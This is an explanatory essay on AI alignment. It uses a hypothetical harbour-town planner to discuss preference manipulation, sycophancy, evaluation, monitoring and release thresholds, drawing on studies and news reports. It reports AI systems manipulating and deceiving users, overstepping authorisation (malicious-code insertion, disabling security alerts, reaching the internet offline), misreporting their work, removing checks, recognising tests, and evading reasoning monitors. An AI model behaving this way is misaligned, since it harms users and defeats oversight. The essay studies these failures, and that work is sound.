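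*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Costello and others in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. By contrast, when Rahman and colleagues told chatbots not to promote any value, the shift they measured had largely faded by the next dilemma.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how well a chatbot manipulates when told to and how often it manipulates. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Teng and colleagues' study concerns only how well a chatbot manipulates when told to.

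### Manipulation that training produced by itself

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used feedback to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. They did not instruct it to manipulate users. The chatbot talked with users simulated by language models, which gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated.

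| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Silence about a failed booking | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

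Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them, and gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to everyone else. It scored the same as before training on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who looked only at average behaviour would have missed the problem.

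Two remedies partly failed. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the chatbot in the booking setting switched from lying about bookings to the subtler fault of raising doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

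When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This doesn't show that the chatbot held a paternalistic theory, since written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer. Still, an engineer who reads the reasoning might find it reassuring.

In exploratory runs, longer horizons of up to ten steps did not increase harm much over horizons of one or two steps. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make such manipulation more effective.

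The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote some of them to be gullible, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small share would be enough, and the 2% result supports this. They also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. For evidence from real people, they cite Wen and others, who found in the same year that RLHF can teach chatbots to mislead human judges about facts and code.

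All these models are small and old by 2026 standards, but the incentive remains. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become too flattering. A more recent concern is what happens as assistants come to know their users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personal models but argues, without demonstrating it, that they could gradually move people towards commercially or politically useful preferences. It calls this "preference laundering" because the system would appear to be serving the user's wishes all along.

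The harbour campaign combines two effects that these experiments demonstrate separately. Teng and colleagues found lasting changes in judgement, but they chose the direction themselves. Williams and colleagues found manipulation that nobody had chosen, though most of it exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see, and none of it involved a measured, lasting change in values. The danger for the town is that a planner discovers for itself that changing the residents gets it better results. The two studies make that plausible but don't show that it has happened.

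### Scoring present wants

The simplest defence is to score every plan by what the resident wants today, so that the campaign adds nothing to a plan's score. The main drawback is lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a record M of its user's values V and, at every step, moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V. The assistant also pulls the user back towards M with strength α, while experience pulls the user with strength w towards E, the values that would work best in current conditions.

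Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v. Leaving out social influence and random changes, these rules imply that the user's values end up behind conditions by

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant's pull (α = 0), the gap is v/w. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, it is four times as large. The user may not notice, because in this model people rely more on an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Their results come from equations and simulations, not from data about people. The model also assumes that some set of values fits the times best, which a resident who resists a bad trend would dispute.

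They favour assistants that adapt. In the formula, a higher λ shortens the gap. But if the harbour planner takes into account that its score will follow the resident's new wants, it again gains from the campaign. Designers have to let the score change without letting the planner gain from the change.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argues for a compromise in which a person whose values change chooses by a weighted sum of their past, present and future values. With equal weights on the resident's present and later wants, the campaign and port score 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, below the park's 1.0. They score higher than the park only if her later wants have more than 83% of the weight. But a more effective campaign that made her value the port at 3 would win even with equal weights. The sum also assumes that a point represents the same amount of value before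 and after her wants change, and learned scores support that assumption no better than they support comparing two residents' scores.

### Penalising influence, and the flood map

Designers could instead subtract points for changing people. Suppose the planner loses k points for every point by which it moves the resident's valuation of the port. The campaign and port then score 1.2 − 1.2k, and the planner chooses the park if k is above about 0.17. To apply the penalty, the planner must estimate what she would have wanted without its campaign, which is difficult when newspapers, neighbours and shipping companies are campaigning too.

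A worse problem is that the penalty also applies to good influence. The shopkeeper by the river wants the port because she underestimates the flood risk, and the flood map would change her mind. A planner penalized for changing her mind has a reason to withhold the map. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in what someone wants. But learned preference models mix the two, and separating them requires deciding which beliefs to treat as correct.

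A broader objection is that all help changes people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people form their preferences partly by acting, using tools and even answering questions. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. On this view, no planner can be neutral, and a design that prevents a planner from influencing people also prevents it from educating them.

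An example from Carroll and colleagues makes the objection precise. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had started. The nudge scores −100 by her preferences while she is tired and 100 by her preferences once she is energised, the same numbers as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the nudge and condemn Bob's conversion, but no formula that uses only these numbers can recommend one and reject the other.

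The objection succeeds against a ban on all influence, but it doesn't make every influence equally acceptable, because the numbers leave out facts that people can check. Diana can stop exercising tomorrow, and the nudge would still work if she knew why the trainer sent it. The flood map is true whichever plan the planner favours. The planner chose the harbour campaign because it raises the score, and the campaign might well fail if the resident knew that. For any influence, designers can therefore ask whether it relies on hiding its purpose, and whether the planner would still choose it if the person's new wants earned no extra points. The answers won't settle every case, but they count against the campaign and not against the map.

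### Consent and moral growth

The planner could also ask people first. Bob would refuse to become a conspiracy theorist, and the resident could refuse the campaign. The planner has to ask beforehand because Bob would approve of his conversion once it had happened, and that approval would prove little. Asking works less well for Diana, who refuses whenever she is tired. She could sign up on a day when she has energy, but then someone must decide what happens when she changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe the same conflict with Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some.

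In Carroll and colleagues' model, people rate only events in the world, so a person can object to being influenced only by giving the influencing action a low rating. The researchers suggest letting people rate the change from one set of wants to another, which could represent consent more directly. The resident might give −0.5 to coming to want the port because of a campaign, and +0.2 to coming to want it after a summer's work on the docks. Her final wants would be the same, but the planner would no longer treat the two routes as equal.

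Individual consent works for a personal trainer but not for a campaign that reaches a whole town, because some residents will agree and others won't. The council would have to decide on the campaign openly, as it would on any other public spending. Even then, a planner that writes the case for the campaign can influence the decision, so someone else should write it.

Consent also doesn't cover changes that nobody plans. Residents will change their minds over twenty years, sometimes for the better, and a planner that always acts on their first answers would deny them the benefit. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from careful thought, and ignore others. When a person's views are still forming, the researchers suggest presenting more cases and aligning the system with the views the person settles on. Kanwal and Tran's wider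 standards require a person's preferences to stay coherent as they develop, rest on sound beliefs and be ones the person endorses on reflection. Scoring preferences against such standards would again raise the question of whose judgement counts, so the standards suit human reviewers better than an automatic rule.

For the riverbank, the council could keep scoring plans by what residents want now, let the planner publish facts but not run campaigns, and ask residents again every few years. People who don't work with the planner should do the asking, and they should ask for reasons. The scores should reflect a resident's new preference for the port if she changed her mind because her daughter found work there, but not if she changed it because of messages the planner sent, at least until she has seen why the planner sent them. To tell these cases apart, the council needs a record of what the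 planner told each resident.

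## Testing the whole system before and after release

The harbour council has to test its complete planner, and keep testing it after it starts work. It could test each part separately, with forecasters checking the world model against past years and residents comparing the preference model's scores with their own answers. But the drawer experiment showed that a planner can fail even when its preference model passes such a test.

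| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the complete planner on new cases, at the search strength it will use | Faults that appear only when the parts work together | Failures in cases unlike the trials |
| Ask independent people to judge the results once they know the consequences | Advice that pleases people and then lets them down | Harms that take longer to appear than the judges can wait |
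| Try the plan in a form the town can undo | Wrong forecasts, and reactions that nobody simulated | Harms that come from permanent works or take years |
| Monitor the planner and its results after release | Rarer faults, and changes in the town | Faults the monitor doesn't look for, and damage done before anyone responds |
| Withdraw the planner if it meets conditions set before the first trial | Bad results that people would be tempted to excuse | Failures that nobody thought to list |

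### Three hundred trials without a failure

A trial could be a past decision in another port, as long as the evaluators know how it turned out and the planner has never had data about it. The planner must compare as many plans in the trials as it will in use. With the rare fault described earlier, the planner still chose good plans on average when it compared 100, but almost always chose a harmful one when it compared 10,000. An evaluator who tested with only 100 plans to save time would approve a planner that does serious harm in use.

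Suppose the planner completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If it failed in 1% of cases, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The evaluators can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The limit also depends on how the evaluators chose and judged the trials.

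| The 300 trials | Upper limit on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| Independent, drawn like real cases, with every failure noticed | 1% |
| The same, but the judges notice only half of the failures | 2% |
| No stormy years, which make up 5% of real cases | 6% |
| Thirty different cases, each in ten nearly identical versions | 10% |

In the third row, the planner might fail in every stormy year, and further trials in calm years would never reveal it.

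### Judging advice after the results are known

A resident who rates a plan right after the planner explains it is rating the results she expects, and the explanation may have made her too hopeful. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges do better if they learn the outcome before giving a rating.

Researchers trained small chatbots to advise shoppers, restaurant customers and students choosing courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot knew the features of the three products. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy, and judged the advice. In ordinary training, the larger model judged the advice immediately after the conversation. In the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before judging. Since that outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, the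 chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

When chatbots were trained on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose during training while the true utility of the purchases fell below zero. One of these chatbots claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained on hindsight judgements correctly told the customer that none had it.

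The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots for a product that met a given requirement. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to return the product. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product had a utility of −1. The utility of buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

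| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would have rated the chatbots equally good. The test was easier than judging a riverbank because the researchers supplied the requirement and buyers could learn immediately whether the product met it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complex chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

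Hindsight can also mislead judges who see only one outcome. The harbour town's first forecast gave a 60% chance of a busy port, the best possible outcome. A judge who compares one outcome of each plan would prefer the port 60% of the time, although the park is better on average. The judges should instead rate many possible outcomes of each plan, so that the council can average the ratings. Some judges should be people the planner has never tried to persuade, because residents won over by a campaign would praise the port even in hindsight.

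### The April 2025 release of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

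OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

- **Offline evaluations**, which run a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.
- **A/B tests**, which give the new version to a small number of users, suggested that these users liked it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking with the model. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style.

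None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding the fault because they measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to please users would score well in both training and the tests. The testers' impressions were vague, but they didn't depend on those ratings, and OpenAI could have followed them up with a specific test before the release.

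The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, hallucination or personality, even when the A/B tests look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an early trial for users who opt in, and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the same week, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.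 Weighting long-term satisfaction is close to judging in hindsight, but it might miss flattery that a user keeps enjoying.

### Pilots and monitoring

OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o because it still had a copy, but the town can't undo dredging the river. The council could start with a pilot, laying turf and benches on one part of the bank for a summer and mooring extra ships at a floating pontoon on another. It would learn how many people visit, how much noise the ships make, and how well the planner had forecast both.

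The council would learn almost nothing about floods from the pilot. The port raises the risk of a serious flood over twenty years from 10% to 40%, or from about 0.5% to 2.5% a year. Even with the whole port in place, there would be a 97.5% chance of no serious flood in the first year. A pontoon also doesn't need the deeper channel that creates the extra risk. The council would have to study the river to assess that risk.

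Developers also run pilots, as OpenAI did when it first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and continued testing before a wider release. But a test may not be reversible. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that in cybersecurity trials by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took real actions without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project.

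Monitoring continues after the pilot, and its value depends on how quickly people respond. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot during training in September 2026, although it was supposed to work offline. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That response would be quick enough for a planner that recommends one stage of works a year, but far too slow for one that operates the lock gates.

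OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists other gaps. Monitors can miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. A harbour planner's flood alarms should therefore reach the council through a channel the planner can't change.

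### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Good results in trials and pilots don't show why a system behaves well, and the reason affects how it behaves in new situations. A chatbot usually answers without using the preference model that helped train it, and it may have learned to give high-scoring answers for reasons its designers didn't intend.

**Goal misgeneralisation** happens when a system learns a goal that earns high scores in training but differs from the intended one, and then pursues it competently in new situations. This can happen even when the score is correct. Suppose the council trains a network to decide which boat enters the lock first, using a score that accurately reflects what residents want. Throughout training, residents want the commuter ferry to go first, and the ferry also pays the highest fee. The network could learn to favour commuters or whoever pays most,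 and would score equally well either way. When cruise ships arrive and pay more than the ferry, a network that learned to favour the highest payer lets them in first and makes the commuters wait.

Another 300 trials with the old mix of boats couldn't distinguish the two goals, but a single trial with a cruise ship could. Evaluators therefore need to think of other goals that would have earned the same scores, and build cases in which those goals lead to different actions. They can't list every such goal, because many different goals are compatible with the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann found for people.

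Asking the network what residents want can't replace such a trial, because the network might correctly answer that they want the ferry to go first and still let the cruise ship in ahead of it. Its answer shows that it can predict people's preferences, but which boat it chooses depends on what it uses that knowledge for.

Some researchers expect this gap to matter more as systems become more capable. A system with false beliefs about people makes wrong predictions, so training that improves its predictions also corrects those beliefs. The same training may not correct a wrong goal, because a wrong goal need not make any prediction worse. A capable system could even use an accurate understanding of its trainers to behave as they wish because doing so temporarily serves a different goal.

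Others reply that developers decide what training rewards, so developers can penalise bad choices as consistently as factual mistakes and correct finer errors as the system improves. This is a good answer for situations that occur in training and that people judge correctly, but a weaker one for situations that developers can't safely stage, such as giving the system full control of a working harbour. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well behaviour in training and tests carries over to real use.

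### When a system recognises a test

That question is harder to answer if the system can tell tests from real use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only about 30 of the 300 trials then provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit evaluators can put on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%.

Awareness of a test can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that what a model takes the test to be for helps explain the difference. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often each would fail.

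The same difficulty affects OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. With so many tasks, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The main doubt is whether the model would behave the same way outside a simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits the results.

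However, Mint reports that in AISI's simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. The two models rank differently in the two sets of results, so neither set is enough to establish which is safer in general.

Engineers can look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning, mainly in tests that told them to. The news site Transformer quotes the company as admitting that it probably couldn't catch the model deliberately underperforming. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that a later version showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some of them.

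Evaluators can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. In some audits, OpenAI uses AI agents that keep changing a task and its setting until a model misbehaves. Models in these audits have used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Such audits show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use.

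### What engineers can inspect in an explicit planner

Defenders of explicit planners can reply that the design removes much of this doubt, because engineers can inspect and change the planner's scores, which they usually can't do with a chatbot. An engineer can check that the harbour planner recommended its highest-scoring plan. She can also lower the park's score from 6.7 to 5.7 in a copy of the planner, which should then recommend the port, which scores 6.2. If the copy still recommends the park, something other than the score is determining the choice.

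The reply is right about how the planner chooses between plans, but other parts of the planner are also trained. If a network generates the plans and never includes a park, the search can't choose one, and the engineer's check will find nothing wrong. She would also have to compare the generated plans with plans that people drew up independently.

Engineers may also want to remove the search to save computing time. After training, AssistanceZero helped people build houses just as well without its simulations. But an assistant that runs without them no longer produces a list of scored alternatives to inspect, so the doubts about trained networks apply again. Even when the list is available, it shows only that the planner acted on its score, as the robot arm did when it left the drawer shut.

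### Deciding to release or withdraw

With GPT-4o, OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts only after it had seen the good results. In September 2026, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name. However, it was less "lazy" when tasks became difficult, and Mint explains that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

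Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In independent tests by the startup Gray Swan, it had the lowest rate of gaming a task's score, at 0.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of the model's poor reporting, so publishing a threshold before the tests would let outsiders check whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed.

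The harbour council must also choose such a threshold. Suppose it would accept a planner that fails in 0.1% of cases but not one that fails in 1%.

| Rule for 300 trials | Chance of rejecting the acceptable planner | Chance of approving the unacceptable one |
|---|---|---|
| Reject after one failure | 26% | 5% |
| Reject after two failures | 4% | 20% |

The stricter rule suits dredging, and the looser one suits ferry timetables, where a mistake is easy to correct. The council should choose before the first trial, because afterwards it would be easy to excuse one failure. It could also decide in advance to withdraw the planner if it hides a flood risk from a household, or if ratings in hindsight fall more than a point below the immediate ones. Since no list covers everything, experienced testers should be able to delay a release while the council investigates a doubt they can't yet explain.

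The conditions should state who outside the team that built the planner can withdraw it, what will replace it, and what must change before it returns. OpenAI restarted a large training run in August 2026 only after new safety and security requirements were in place. After the September pause, it resumed training its most capable models with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg. The council should also recheck its conditions before each permanent step, because withdrawing the planner won't undo the dredging.
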